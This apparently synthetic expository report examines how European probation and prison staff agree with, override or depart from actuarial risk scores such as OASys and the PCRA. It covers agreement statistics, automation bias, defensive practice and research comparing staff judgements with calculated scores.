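# Professional Override and Staff Reliance on Risk Scores in European Probation and Prisons

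## Risk scores, staff judgement and what an agreement rate can show

Probation officers supervise people who are serving a sentence in the community or who have been released from prison on conditions. Prison staff decide or advise on matters such as leave, security and early release. Both must forecast whether someone will reoffend. In England and Wales, Catalonia, the rest of Spain, the Netherlands and elsewhere, staff do this with a risk tool, which is a fixed set of questions about a person and a rule that combines the answers into an estimate of the chance of reoffending or other harm.

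Staff are formally free to disagree with the tool's result, but how free they are in practice is hard to establish. The easiest figure to compute is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the staff member's final level equals the tool's level. A rate of 95% could arise because staff never question the tool, or because they never look at its result and most cases are easy enough that they reach the same level themselves.

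### From answers to a level

Federal probation officers in the United States use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA). The officer scores 15 items about a person's criminal history, work and education, drug use, friends and attitudes, and the points add up to a total between 0 and 18 (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020, *Risk Assessment Overrides*). This total is an actuarial score, which means that a fixed formula calculates it from recorded facts, with no judgement after someone has entered the answers. Cut-offs then turn the score into the risk level that everyone uses from then on. A score of 0 to 5 is low, 6 to 9 low/moderate, 10 to 12 moderate, and 13 or more high.

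Other tools give each answer its own weight and express the result as a percentage. If a tool gives a man a 20% chance of reoffending within two years, it predicts that about 20 of every 100 people with his answers will reoffend in that time. An officer cannot tell from the percentage whether the man will be one of the 20.

Staff use discretion at three points, only one of which is easy to see. The first is when they code the answers. Some items, such as age, are factual, but officers must judge from an interview whether someone's friends are a bad influence, and two officers may judge differently. One PCRA cut-off falls between nine and ten points, so a single doubtful answer can change the risk level. An officer who thinks the level is too low could in principle raise it by reconsidering an answer, and the file would show no disagreement.

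Staff judgement is visible when staff set or change the risk level. They then decide how often to see the person, which conditions to recommend and whether to grant leave. At this stage, they can disagree with a recommendation without disagreeing about the risk. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) makes this point about a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County in the United States, where staff decide which calls to investigate. A call worker may accept the risk estimate and still act against it, because resources, recent investigations and what the caller said also matter.

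### Three divisions of labour

In the simplest design, staff enter the answers and a formula sets the risk level. The calculated reoffending predictors in OASys, the assessment system of England and Wales, work this way. An agreement rate is meaningless for such a level because nobody makes a second judgement to compare with it. Any discretion staff have is in how they code the answers and what they decide to do about the result.

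In an override design, the tool proposes a risk level and staff may raise or lower it, with each change recorded as an override. Catalan prison staff validate or change the levels RisCanvi proposes in this way, and US federal officers can override the PCRA. According to Cohen and colleagues, federal officers must write a full justification for a discretionary override, and a supervisor must approve every override. Accepting the proposed level takes no such effort, so some of the agreement in such a system is likely to mean only that staff had no objection worth the trouble. Some overrides also don't reflect a view of the individual, because federal policy permits them for whole categories of people, such as those with convictions for sex offences.

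The remaining design is structured professional judgement, in which staff rate a set list of factors and then decide the final risk level themselves. An actuarial score may be one input. By its own account, in the Algorithm Register's public entry *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, the Dutch probation service uses OxRec in this way, and the officer always makes the final choice. HM Prison and Probation Service's *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance 2020* (2020; March 2026 version) likewise calls the score a "starting point" for the level of serious harm, which staff in England and Wales judge for themselves.

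When staff form their own level and it differs from the tool's result, they make a departure rather than an override, because the tool's result stays on the record unchanged. To count agreement, a researcher has to match two scales that may measure different things. A calculated percentage can refer to any proven serious offence within two years, while a judged level of harm may depend on how soon the harm could happen, so the two can differ without contradicting each other.

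### Biases, base rates and the AUC

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's result too readily, including when it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, cites a standard definition that covers errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, where they follow a wrong instruction. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which correct software alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect alerts increased them by 86.6%, compared with prescribing without computer support.

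Anchoring occurs when a number someone has already seen pulls their later judgement towards it. For example, an officer who would have put a woman's chance of reoffending at 40% first sees a score of 15% and settles on 25%. This can happen even if the officer does not trust the tool or notice its influence. The agreement rate may not show the shift, because 25% and 40% can fall in the same risk level.

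Defensive practice means choosing the decision that will be easiest to justify if something goes wrong, rather than the one best supported by the case. For example, an officer might record a man as high risk despite thinking he is medium risk, because a murder by someone rated medium would lead to an inquiry and a year of needless supervision would not. HM Prison and Probation Service asks its staff for "defensible decisions", meaning decisions with a recorded rationale, but a worried officer could take this as a request for defensive ones. The service's guidance used to warn staff against inflating risk out of anxiety or to obtain resources. The January 2026 revision removed that warning, and the version log does not explain why.

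The base rate is the share of the whole group that goes on to do what the tool or the officer is predicting. HM Prison and Probation Service says that under 0.5% of its caseload commits an offence serious enough for a Serious Further Offence review. Predicting "no" for everyone would therefore be right more than 99.5% of the time but would identify none of the people who go on to commit such an offence. A low base rate also makes positive predictions less reliable. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example in which 1% of women at screening have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women. Among 1,000 women, it will correctly flag 8 and wrongly flag 99, so only about 7% of those with a positive result have the disease. Physicians often get this wrong, and an officer who treats a high risk level as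 a prediction that the person will offend makes the same mistake.

Researchers commonly grade risk tools by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. An AUC of 0.70 means the reoffender has the higher score in about 70 of every 100 such pairs. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Ties count as half, which matters when researchers compute the AUC from risk levels instead of raw scores. If staff move nearly everyone into "high", most pairs tie and the AUC falls towards 0.5. The AUC also depends only on how a tool ranks people, so doubling a set of accurate risk percentages would make them wrong without changing the AUC.

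### How much agreement comes free

Low base rates also affect agreement, because they lead everyone to use the low level most of the time. Suppose two raters each put 90% of people in low, 8% in medium and 2% in high, without looking at the case or each other's ratings. The chance that both choose low is 0.90 × 0.90, or 81%. Adding the chances that both choose medium or both choose high brings the agreement expected from the distribution alone to about 82%.

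| Level | Share each rater uses | Both choose it by chance | Share each rater uses | Both choose it by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 81% | 60% | 36% |
| Medium | 8% | 0.64% | 30% | 9% |
| High | 2% | 0.04% | 10% | 1% |
| Total | 100% | about 82% | 100% | 46% |

Two people each choosing at random among three categories would agree in about 82% of cases under the 90/8/2 split and 46% under a 60/30/10 split.

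Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the chance agreement, and divides by the most that anyone could have achieved above chance:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

If observed agreement is 80% under the 60/30/10 split, kappa is (0.80 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or about 0.63, which puts agreement about 63% of the way from chance to perfect. Under the 90/8/2 split, the same 80% gives a kappa of about −0.09, slightly worse than chance. An agreement rate is therefore almost impossible to interpret without the distribution of risk levels.

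Kappa corrects for agreement that comes from chance but not for agreement that comes from competence, which is a serious limitation for questions about staff and risk tools. A tool and an officer both use previous convictions, age and drug use, and in many systems the officer has personally entered the answers from which the tool calculates the score. They ought to agree more often than chance would predict. An officer who copies every score has a kappa of 1, but a careful officer who never saw a score could also have a high kappa.

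### Agreement is not reliance

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), offers a definition that gets past this. Reliance is the probability that a person ends up with the tool's recommendation, given that the person's own prediction was different. In symbols,

γ = Pr[a = y<sup>AI</sup> | y<sup>AI</sup> ≠ y<sup>H</sup>]

where a is the final decision, y<sup>AI</sup> the tool's recommendation and y<sup>H</sup> the person's own. When the person and the tool start from the same answer, reliance has no value at all. Von Felten and colleagues exclude such cases for the same reason: nobody can tell whether the person leaned on the advice or would have reached the answer anyway.

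Officers with the same agreement rate can rely on the tool to different degrees. For example, two hypothetical officers each handle 100 cases. Officer A's own view matches the tool's risk level in 80, and she gives way to the tool in 5 of the other 20. Officer B's own view matches in only 40, and he gives way in 45 of the other 60. Both have an agreement rate of 85%, but Officer A's reliance, the share of initial disagreements in which she gives way, is 25%, and Officer B's is 75%.

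Published research does not always distinguish agreement from automation bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias by the rate at which participants agreed with the AI's recommendations. That measure would wrongly give Officers A and B the same bias score.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that eight reported an agreement rate and eight reported a "switch fraction", the share of all decisions people changed after seeing the advice. The switch fraction does distinguish the officers (5% against 45%), but it doesn't show whether the changes were improvements. Researchers can only judge that if they know who was right, and von Felten and colleagues use two measures that take this into account. The first is the share of cases in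 which people who start out wrong switch to correct advice. The second is the share in which people who start out right reject wrong advice. Ideally both equal 1.

These measures work better for questions with a known answer than for probation decisions. A diagnosis is right or wrong when it is made, but reoffending is a future event that no method can predict with certainty, and if a man with a 20% estimate reoffends, that does not prove the estimate wrong. Guo and colleagues object more generally to grading reliance by whether each piece of advice turned out correct. They instead compare expected results over many cases, and separate the shortfall from following the tool too often or too seldom from the shortfall from following it in the wrong cases. An officer who defers to the tool exactly as often as she should can still do harm if she overrides it in cases where it was the better guide.

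### Evidence that could settle it

The most direct evidence of a score's influence comes from recording a person's judgement before they see it. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had participants decide, see the advice, and then decide again. These experiments are somewhat artificial, because committing to a first answer may make people defend it, and 20 of the 22 studies relied on lay participants or crowd workers rather than practitioners. In real casework, an officer who fills in the tool's questions knows what went into the score and may guess the result before it appears, so even a judgement written down beforehand may not be wholly independent.

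If staff are randomly assigned to see the score or not, nobody has to give a first answer before seeing it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) explains how to estimate reliance by comparing the two groups. If 40% of people without the advice disagree with the tool about a case, and 30% of people with the advice do, the advice has reduced disagreement by a quarter.

Field trials of this kind exist for judges deciding on release before trial. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where court staff gave the judge scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool built on nine factors, only when the case number ended in an even digit. *Triage Score* (2026) reports a trial in Utah that also randomised whether case files included the PSA. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in court, reports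 that in the first field trial of the PSA, judges who saw it followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their rates of wrongly releasing and wrongly detaining people did not differ significantly from those of judges without it.

The comparison makes the 70% figure much weaker evidence of deference than it seems on its own. It does not prove that the judges ignored the tool, since changes in both directions could have cancelled out. It would be more useful to know how often judges without the scores made the decision that the tool would have recommended. *Man and machine* concludes that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance, and adds that nearly all of it comes from the United States. European probation officers are in a rather different position from a judge at a first hearing, because they often complete the tool themselves and work with the person for months.

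Cases in which the tool is known to be wrong provide another test, since good judgement by staff is unlikely to explain their agreement with a faulty score. A software fault in Allegheny County's screening tool produced such cases. The tool gives each call a score from 1 to 20, and after its launch in August 2016 the fault fed wrong values, often zeros, into some of the calculations. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recomputed the scores that staff should have seen. They found that call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score misstated the risk, even where rejecting it required a supervisor's approval.

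That is good evidence that workers in that office did not accept the scores blindly. But most of the errors were small, and the workers could check the score against the caller's account and the underlying administrative records. Staff who know a case only through the tool's own questions would have much less chance of noticing an error.

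## England and Wales: calculated scores and judged harm levels in OASys

England and Wales introduced the Offender Assessment System (OASys) in 2001. An assessor, who is a probation officer or member of prison staff, answers questions about a person's offending, housing, work, relationships, drinking, drug use, thinking and attitudes. Formulas use some of the answers to calculate the chance of reoffending. The assessor then separately judges the person's Risk of Serious Harm as low, medium, high or very high. Serious harm means a life-threatening or traumatic event from which recovery is likely to be difficult or impossible. Staff usually know things about a person that the formulas leave out, and they can use that knowledge when judging the risk of harm.

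The judged level has the larger practical effect, since it determines how closely staff supervise and monitor someone and what restrictions they propose.

### What the formulas calculate

The main score for serious offending is the Combined Serious Reoffending Predictor (CSRP). It estimates the chance that a person will commit a seriously harmful offence within two years and receive a conviction or other formal sanction for it. For men with a history of sexual offending, it combines a score for serious violence with two scores for sexual offending. The Violent Reoffending Predictor (VRP) covers violence of all kinds, and staff use it mainly for less serious offences such as common assault. Version 3.3 of the guidance from HM Prison and Probation Service, issued in March 2026, divides the two scores into these bands:

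| Band | CSRP, chance within two years | VRP, chance within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Low | under 1% | 0–29% |
| Medium | 1–2.99% | 30–59% |
| High | 3–6.89% | 60–79% |
| Very high | 6.9% or more | 80–99% |

A "high" CSRP starts at only 3%, but that is nearly twice the average for people supervised in the community, which was about 1.6% in June 2023.

Staff can change these percentages only by changing the answers. The guidance tells them to recalculate the CSRP at key points in a sentence because answers about drinking or temper may have changed. The serious-violence part of the score also falls for each month that someone spends in the community without a new conviction or a return to custody, up to 36 months. The sexual offending scores use only fixed facts such as age and criminal history, so progress in treatment does not affect them.

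### From screening to a harm level

The harm assessment begins with a screening. Staff completed it in every case to find out whether a full analysis was necessary, according to *A compendium of research and analysis on the Offender Assessment System (OASys)* (Moore, 2015), an official collection of research from 2009 to 2013. The screening consisted mostly of fixed questions, such as whether the person had ever been convicted of any of a list of serious offences. A "yes" normally led to the full analysis.

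Two more questions let assessors depart from that result. The first was whether anything else about the person called for a full analysis. The second let them skip an analysis that the earlier answers required, if they were confident that the person was unlikely to cause serious harm. They had to give evidence for skipping it, and a senior practitioner had to countersign. In OASys, both were called "overrides", but they affected only how thoroughly staff would look at the case, not the risk level.

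After the full analysis, staff separately rated the risk to children, known adults, the general public and staff, once for the community and once for custody. A ninth rating covered the risk to other prisoners. The highest of the four community ratings was the standard summary and is the figure analysed in Moore's collection.

Under the current guidance, staff start from the scores, consider the risk and protective factors in the individual case, ask how soon harm could happen, and then assign a harm level. The guidance says that the most accurate assessments "combine the best of actuarial methods of prediction with structured, evidence based professional judgement".

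The second step risks double counting. The CSRP already takes account of alcohol misuse and problems with thinking and behaviour, so an officer who sees a medium score and raises the level because the man misuses alcohol counts the same fact twice. The guidance acknowledges this overlap and asks staff to be clear about which circumstances the score leaves out, though it does not expect them to know the mathematics.

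The levels also have verbal definitions, which fit the score bands poorly. Someone is a medium risk if they could cause serious harm but are unlikely to do so unless their circumstances change. At high risk, serious harm could happen at any time. At very high risk, it is "more likely than not to happen imminently". Taken literally, that is a chance above 50% in the near future, whereas the very high CSRP band starts at 6.9% over two years. The guidance calls for a score in the high band or above for both of the top two levels, so only the judgement about immediacy can separate them.

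### Departing from the score

To rate someone high despite a lower score, an assessor needs a "clear rationale for why the scores underestimate the likelihood of seriously harmful offending". To rate someone low despite a higher score, they must explain why the score overestimates the risk.

| Output | What sets it | Can staff change it? | What staff must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRP and VRP | A formula | Only by changing an answer | Answer the OASys questions |
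| Sexual offending scores | A formula using fixed facts | Only by correcting a fact | Enter the facts |
| Whether to do a full harm analysis, as Moore describes it | Fixed screening questions | Yes, in both directions | Give evidence for skipping it and obtain a senior practitioner's countersignature |
| Risk of Serious Harm level | The assessor's judgement | Yes, upward or downward | Complete a formal OASys assessment and record the reasons |

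Assessors must record their reasons and evidence whether or not they agree with the score, and explain why they gave less weight to any contrary evidence. Departing from the score therefore adds less work than overriding the American PCRA, where only disagreement needs a written justification. But staff must complete a formal assessment to change a level, so leaving last year's level in place is always easier. The guidance recommends that staff discuss the line between medium and high with colleagues or a manager, but does not itself require anyone to countersign the level.

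It also gives good reasons for departing from the CSRP. The score does not predict child neglect or extremist offending, and it leaves out foreign convictions that the UK authorities do not know about. It may also be too low for someone convicted of a lesser offence after a plea bargain.

Staff also have some choice about which score to depart from. Under the guidance, they should use the scores that predict the most significant harmful behaviour in the case, and one person can have a low CSRP and a high VRP. In one worked example, Mr Y murdered someone in his early twenties and has since spent six years in the community with a job and a stable relationship. The assessor rates him low and cites his low VRP in support, which is odd because the guidance elsewhere describes the VRP as mainly for less serious violence.

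In another example, the assessor rates Mr X above his calculated score. His CSRP is medium, but he has been fighting in prison, and staff found a makeshift weapon hidden in his cell. The score does not reflect these incidents because they did not lead to a conviction. The assessor admits that the score already covers many of his other problems, such as impulsivity, and rates him high because of the weapon and his continuing disputes over drugs.

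The guidance is less supportive of departing from the scores in domestic abuse cases. It states that the scores predict proven reoffending as accurately for people with domestic abuse concerns as for others, and that overriding them in these cases usually makes predictions less accurate, but it cites no study for either claim. Officers might expect the scores to be too low because so much abuse never leads to a conviction, and a test based on proven offences cannot establish whether an officer was right about abuse that nobody reported. In the guidance's own example of a domestic abuser, Mr Z has a high CSRP, and the assessor argues that frequent police callouts suggest even this may be too low.

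### Would another assessor choose the same level?

The best evidence on this question in Moore's collection is old and describes an earlier version of the process. In a 2009 study summarised by Moore, Morton examined agreement between assessors on three case studies, with an overall sample of 178. On two of the cases, assessors agreed poorly on the highest level of risk, and even on whether a full analysis was necessary. The study compared assessors with each other, so it does not show how often staff agreed with a score.

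The collection's chapter on harm ratings compared 42 probation areas, using 125,690 assessments from the second half of 2008. The researchers used a ten-item checklist, age and gender to predict how many people each area would rate high or very high. The checklist predicted staff ratings well. In assessments from 2005 to 2008, staff gave a high or very high rating to 0.3% of people with no checklist items and 69.8% of those with six or more.

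Large differences between areas remained. Of the two areas below, Lincolnshire had the riskier caseload, but Merseyside gave high or very high ratings more than twice as often.

| Area | Predicted high or very high | Actual high or very high |
|---|---|---|
| Lincolnshire | 9.8% | 5.4% |
| Merseyside | 8.2% | 12.5% |

In 26 of the 42 areas, the actual rate was significantly below the prediction, and in 10, including London and Greater Manchester, it was significantly above. Areas with more serious violence and weapon use in their caseloads tended to exceed their predictions. Staff there may have known about dangers that the checklist missed. Each area may also have developed its own idea of what "high" meant, which would be harder to defend to someone whose level depended on where they lived.

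Use of the two screening questions varied even more. Assessors said that something else called for a full analysis in 16% of cases in Bedfordshire and Surrey and in 56% in North Wales. This difference had limited effect, because that answer was the sole reason for doing the analysis in only 2% of cases. The exemption mattered more. Staff used it in 2% of cases in Hampshire and 26% in Humberside, so requiring a countersignature for each use evidently did not produce a common standard. The chapter suggests that the higher figure was more than one would expect.

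The chapter also reports that the share of people rated high or very high rose from 5.8% in the first half of 2005 to 9.9% in the second half of 2008. The predicted share rose from 6.2% to 9.7%, so changes in the caseload account for nearly all of the increase, and it is weak evidence that staff were becoming more defensive. The share rated medium rose much more, from 32% to 54%, probably partly because a policy change ended the routine use of OASys for the lowest-risk cases.

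### Judged levels against a calculated score

The same chapter reports a test of whether the judged levels predicted serious reoffending. Researchers matched 205,448 probation assessments to police records and followed each person for 24 months. (The chapter gives two end dates for the assessments, March 2008 in its method section and mid-July 2006 in its summary.) The researchers counted proven "grave" offences, meaning homicide, attempted murder, wounding, rape, arson, robbery and aggravated burglary. 5,713 people, or 2.8%, committed one.

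They compared the harm levels with the OASys Violence Predictor (OVP1), an actuarial score for violent reoffending. To make the AUCs comparable, they first divided the OVP1 scores into four groups the same sizes as the staff's harm-level groups.

| Level | People in each group | Grave reoffending by judged level | Grave reoffending by OVP1 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 96,271 | 1,704 (1.8%) | 809 (0.8%) |
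| Medium | 95,412 | 3,317 (3.5%) | 3,528 (3.7%) |
| High | 13,341 | 669 (5.0%) | 1,287 (9.7%) |
| Very high | 424 | 23 (5.4%) | 89 (21.0%) |

The AUC was 0.60 for the levels judged by staff and 0.70 for the calculated score. Staff judgments were better than chance, but outcomes barely differed between their top two levels. Staff placed 12% of the people who went on to commit a grave offence in those two levels. Using the score to fill the same number of places would have included 24% of them.

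No assessor had seen an OVP1 score, because OVP1 came into use only in August 2009, after all of these assessments. OASys already included an older score for reconviction in general, which may have influenced some assessors. The 0.60 therefore measures structured judgement made without a score for serious violence. It does not measure how well staff judge now that they start from such a score, or how far they rely on it.

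Supervision may have made the ratings look less accurate than they were, if staff supervised people rated high more closely and this prevented offences. The researchers tested this on 42,631 people whose sentences involved no supervision or rehabilitation work, such as those given only unpaid work or a curfew. The AUCs were again 0.60 and 0.70. This is good evidence that supervision does not explain the gap, but only 560 people in this group were rated high or very high, so the test was weakest for those ratings, where supervision would matter most.

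The choice of offences explains some of the gap. OVP1 was designed to predict violence, including robbery, while staff judging serious harm must also consider sexual offences. When the researchers used a narrower definition of violence and added more sexual offences, the AUC was 0.67 for OVP1 and 0.61 for the staff judgements, narrowing the gap from 0.10 to 0.06.

A harder problem to resolve is that the study excluded people who returned to custody for breaching their conditions before committing any grave offence. Officers may have correctly judged some of them to be dangerous and acted to stop them. The harm level is also supposed to reflect who is at risk and how soon, and a count of convictions over two years tests neither. Philip Howard, who co-wrote the chapter, had also helped to develop OVP1. These problems seem unlikely to account for a difference as large as the one in the table,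 but the comparison was made on terms that favoured the score.

The chapter does not report how often the judged level and the score conflicted for the same person, but its totals imply a minimum. Staff rated 1,704 eventual grave reoffenders low, while only 809 eventual grave reoffenders were in the lowest OVP1 group. At least 895 of those whom staff rated low must therefore have been in a higher OVP1 group. By the same arithmetic, staff gave a medium or higher rating to at least 895 people who were in the lowest OVP1 group and committed no grave offence. The true numbers could be many times larger.

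According to the chapter, giving scores more influence over harm ratings would probably improve public protection. This conclusion led to a new score, the Risk of Serious Recidivism (RSR), which staff used alongside the harm level to decide whether the public probation service or a contracted company would supervise someone. Few assessors wanted less discretion. In a survey of over 1,000 of them, also in the collection, seven in ten said OASys required about the right amount of professional judgement, and about a quarter said it required too little.

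### What the 2025 study adds

A later Ministry of Justice study examined what the score for serious violence leaves out, though it did not test the harm levels. *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025) followed 274,811 people who had a conviction and a full OASys assessment before January 2015. Over nine years, 4.5% of the men and 1.9% of the women were convicted of homicide or other serious non-sexual violence.

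The researchers built new models from more than 1,500 variables, drawn from probation, prison and police records. They assessed the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare outcomes better than the AUC. Precision is the share of flagged people who go on to commit the offence, and recall is the share of people who commit the offence that the model had flagged. Random guessing would score the base rate, which was 0.045 for men. Their preferred model scored 0.139 for men, compared with 0.137 for a conventional statistical model of the kind already in use. About one in five of the men it flagged as likely to commit serious violence went on to do so, as did about one in 15 of the women.

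All the new models did better than the serious-violence part of the RSR, but the study does not report that score's result, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

The most precise indicators for men were violent incidents in prison, especially assaults on staff. Men under 25 who had assaulted prison staff were four times as likely as the average person in the study to commit serious violence later. The RSR did not use this information, but assessors could see it because OASys includes questions about behaviour in prison. This supports the kind of departure in the guidance's Mr X example. Overall, though, the prison data raised the model's score for men only slightly, from 0.133 to 0.139. The study does not examine whether officers give such incidents the right weight.

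Evidence for departures based on other unconvicted behaviour is weaker. Two police forces supplied records of dropped charges and of incidents that led to no charge, but adding them to the model did not improve its predictions. Setchi and colleagues caution that these records covered only about 8% of the people in the study and that strict rules on deleting old data had reduced their number. The records also excluded callouts to domestic incidents, which the assessor relies on in the example of Mr Z.

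The study also could not measure the value of an officer's current knowledge of a person. An officer who sees someone every week may know that he has just lost his flat, but the study used each person's last OASys answers before 2015 to predict what they would do over the following nine years, and some of those answers were already years old. Housing problems were weak predictors, possibly because the recorded answers were out of date.

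The research had no immediate effect on practice. Its main recommendation was that future scores for serious violence include incidents in prison. When the March 2026 guidance introduced the CSRP and the other updated predictors, it kept the four steps and the requirement to set the harm level through OASys. It still says the score does not account for Mr X's fights or his hidden weapon, so the assessor must decide how much weight to give them.

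## What probation officers do when a score and their own view conflict

Officers in England and Wales may set the harm level above or below what a score suggests, but they seem more willing to raise it than to lower it. In *The Nuts and Bolts of Risk Assessment* (2010), Maria Ansbro studied English assessments in which the actuarial information conflicted with the officer's own judgement, and found that officers departed from low scores more readily than from high ones. The original score stayed on the record.

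Cases chosen because the officer disagreed with the score cannot show how often officers disagree overall. Counting them can also mislead about whether officers are more willing to raise the assessed risk or lower it. Suppose 900 people have low scores and 100 have high ones. If officers raise 5% of the low cases and lower 20% of the high ones, they will raise 45 and lower 20, even though they are four times as likely to depart from a high score as from a low one. Ansbro's finding is easier to believe because officers have an obvious reason to behave as it describes.

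### Only one kind of mistake leads to a review

When someone under supervision is charged with a serious further offence, HM Prison and Probation Service usually reviews the case. The Justice Secretary can also ask HM Inspectorate of Probation to independently review a high-profile case. The official aim is to improve practice, but practitioners and managers have said in surveys and interviews that the process can feel like an exercise in "blame and shame", according to the inspectorate's *Serious Further Offence reviews* (2026). The officers involved may also suffer guilt, anxiety and depression.

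An officer who rates a medium-risk man as high risk is unlikely to face the consequences that can follow when an officer misses a danger. The man has to report more often and may lose a chance to live where he wants. If he commits no offence, the officer can believe that the supervision worked, and nobody can prove otherwise. The man may complain, but he cannot point to an event that shows the rating was wrong. Officers therefore get almost no feedback about the dangers they exaggerate, unlike those they miss.

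Recent research suggests that staff still face this pressure. Carr, Annison and colleagues, in *Constrained Voice and Complicated Loyalty*, interviewed probation staff in one region about why they stay in the service or leave it. One of the main themes was "heightened responsibilisation", which roughly means making individuals more answerable for what happens. The interviews were not about risk levels, so they are evidence that the pressure exists, but not that it affects ratings.

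Inspections may add to the pressure on officers to be cautious. In a review of public protection in the South Central region, HM Inspectorate of Probation examined 56 cases that began in March and April 2025. It found good work with other agencies and "professional curiosity" in some cases, but not consistently. Asking how well probation keeps people safe is reasonable, but it is more likely to reveal an overlooked danger than a needless restriction.

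Fear can also raise a rating when the officer is not trying to protect themselves. Russell Webster, who writes about criminal justice research, describes "dread risks", where practitioners focus on how terrible an event would be and fail to work out how likely it is. These officers believe the person is dangerous, whereas officers practising defensively privately judge the risk to be low but record a higher level.

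### How a 2% chance becomes a high rating

A small calculation shows how this could happen. An officer privately thinks that a man has a 2% chance of causing serious harm. She can leave his risk rating at medium or raise it to high. Raising it means extra appointments and paperwork, a burden of one unit. If he seriously harms someone while rated medium, the review and her self-reproach are a burden of 100 units. If he does so while rated high, she can show that she saw the danger, so the review is a burden of only 20 units, in addition to the one unit for raising his rating.

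| What happens | Her view of the chance | Her cost if she leaves him at medium | Her cost if she raises him to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious harm | 98% | 0 | 1 |
| Serious harm | 2% | 100 | 21 |
| Average cost | | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Raising the level gives her a lower expected loss, even though she is 98% sure that he will harm nobody. If p is the chance of serious harm, her expected loss is 100p if she leaves the level alone and 1 + 20p if she raises it. The two are equal when p is 1.25%, and above that she does better by raising the level. These losses are invented, but the average score for serious reoffending among people supervised in the community in England and Wales was about 1.6%, so an officer facing them would have a personal reason to rate the average person high.

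Suppose the man has a high score and she thinks it is wrong. If she lowers the level and he then harms someone, the reviewer will find a written warning that she rejected. Say this doubles her penalty to 200 units. She will now lower the level only if she thinks the chance that he will harm someone is below about 0.56% (from 200p = 1 + 20p). If she privately estimates a 1% chance for each of two men, she would leave the one with a low score at medium and keep the one with a high score at high.

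Fear of blame encourages officers to rate risk above a low score only when that score would give them little protection in a review. In England and Wales, a low score is a weak excuse because the guidance makes staff responsible for judging what the score leaves out. In a system where reviewers accepted "the score was low" as a complete answer, the safest course would be to copy every score, and the same fear could produce much higher agreement with the tool.

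### When caution is the right answer

The officer's calculation leaves out the possible victim and the man himself. Raising the level may be correct once they are included. Serious harm is so much worse than an extra appointment that a 2% chance of it can justify precautions, just as people insure houses that will almost certainly not burn down.

Suppose closer supervision would prevent a quarter of serious offences. Among 200 people who each have a 2% chance of committing one, four would otherwise do so, and closer supervision would stop one of them. That seems worthwhile if it means another appointment each month, but it is much harder to defend if it means that 200 people can't live with their children. Whether closer supervision is justified depends on how well it works, but in the table, raising the level would benefit the officer personally just as much if it prevented no offences.

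The case for caution is strongest when the score doesn't measure the harm in question. A man can have a very low score for serious reoffending while his former partner describes credible threats against their child. An officer can rate him high risk without contradicting the score, because a low score is no evidence against a type of harm the formula doesn't predict. *The quality of public protection work in probation* (2025), from the inspectorate for England and Wales, accepts that nobody can eliminate all risk but says the public can expect staff to take "all reasonable action" to prevent serious harm. Ignoring the threats because of a low score would not meet that standard.

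This argument justifies departing from a score only because of information the score leaves out, and it should apply to lowering risk levels as well as raising them. A formula may miss a new threat, but it may also miss a new job or the end of a violent friendship. If officers use such knowledge mainly to raise levels, they may be learning mostly bad news, which is plausible with people already under supervision, or bad news may be safer to act on. Ansbro's asymmetry is consistent with either explanation.

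### Can the studies tell defensible from defensive?

Hazel Kemshall, a British researcher on risk in probation, is usually credited with the idea of the defensible decision. To make one, the officer gathers the available information, follows the procedures, and records the reasons. A defensible decision can set the risk level high or low, and a bad outcome does not make it wrong. Whether a decision is defensive depends on the officer's motive.

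Two officers could both rate a man high risk and record the same reasons, that he has started drinking again and refuses to discuss his former partner. One believes the rating, while the other thinks he is medium risk but fears an inquiry if he reoffends. Their files are identical, and both decisions look defensible. Requiring officers to record their reasons will therefore expose careless ratings, but not a defensive rating by an officer who writes well.

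Officers' own accounts are therefore the most direct evidence of motive. For *A Risky Business*, Thornton asked groups of English probation officers in six locations to discuss invented cases. She reports that defensive decision-making was conscious and widespread, driven by a "fear of getting it wrong". Assessments also varied with the officer's faith in the tools, the influence of middle managers, local practice, and how honest the person being assessed seemed.

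Thornton was a senior probation manager, and her officers admitted to something that reflects badly on them, which makes the finding more credible. But they were talking in groups about invented people. It is easy to complain about blame among colleagues, and an officer who feels defensive may still record the risk level she believes is right. The published summary doesn't say how many officers took part or how many risk levels they would have raised, so it is much better evidence that defensive practice exists than of its extent.

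The evidence from case files is weaker. In *Mentally Disordered Offenders* (2006), Fitzgibbon and Green examined ten cases from a large metropolitan probation area, chosen at random from 24 involving people with signs of mental disorder. They concluded that OASys assessments were often "inaccurate and defensive" and "erred on the side of caution to protect the case worker". They do not say how many assessments this applied to, and they inferred the motive from documents without interviewing the officers.

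Their own findings suggest another explanation. Many assessments left out suicide attempts, psychiatric treatment or domestic violence recorded in the case files. In one case, the court had repeatedly asked for a psychiatric report that nobody produced, and the original charge had been more serious than the final one. The OASys assessment reflected neither fact. The supervisor later seemed surprised to learn from a mental health worker that the man had been a psychiatric inpatient while under supervision.

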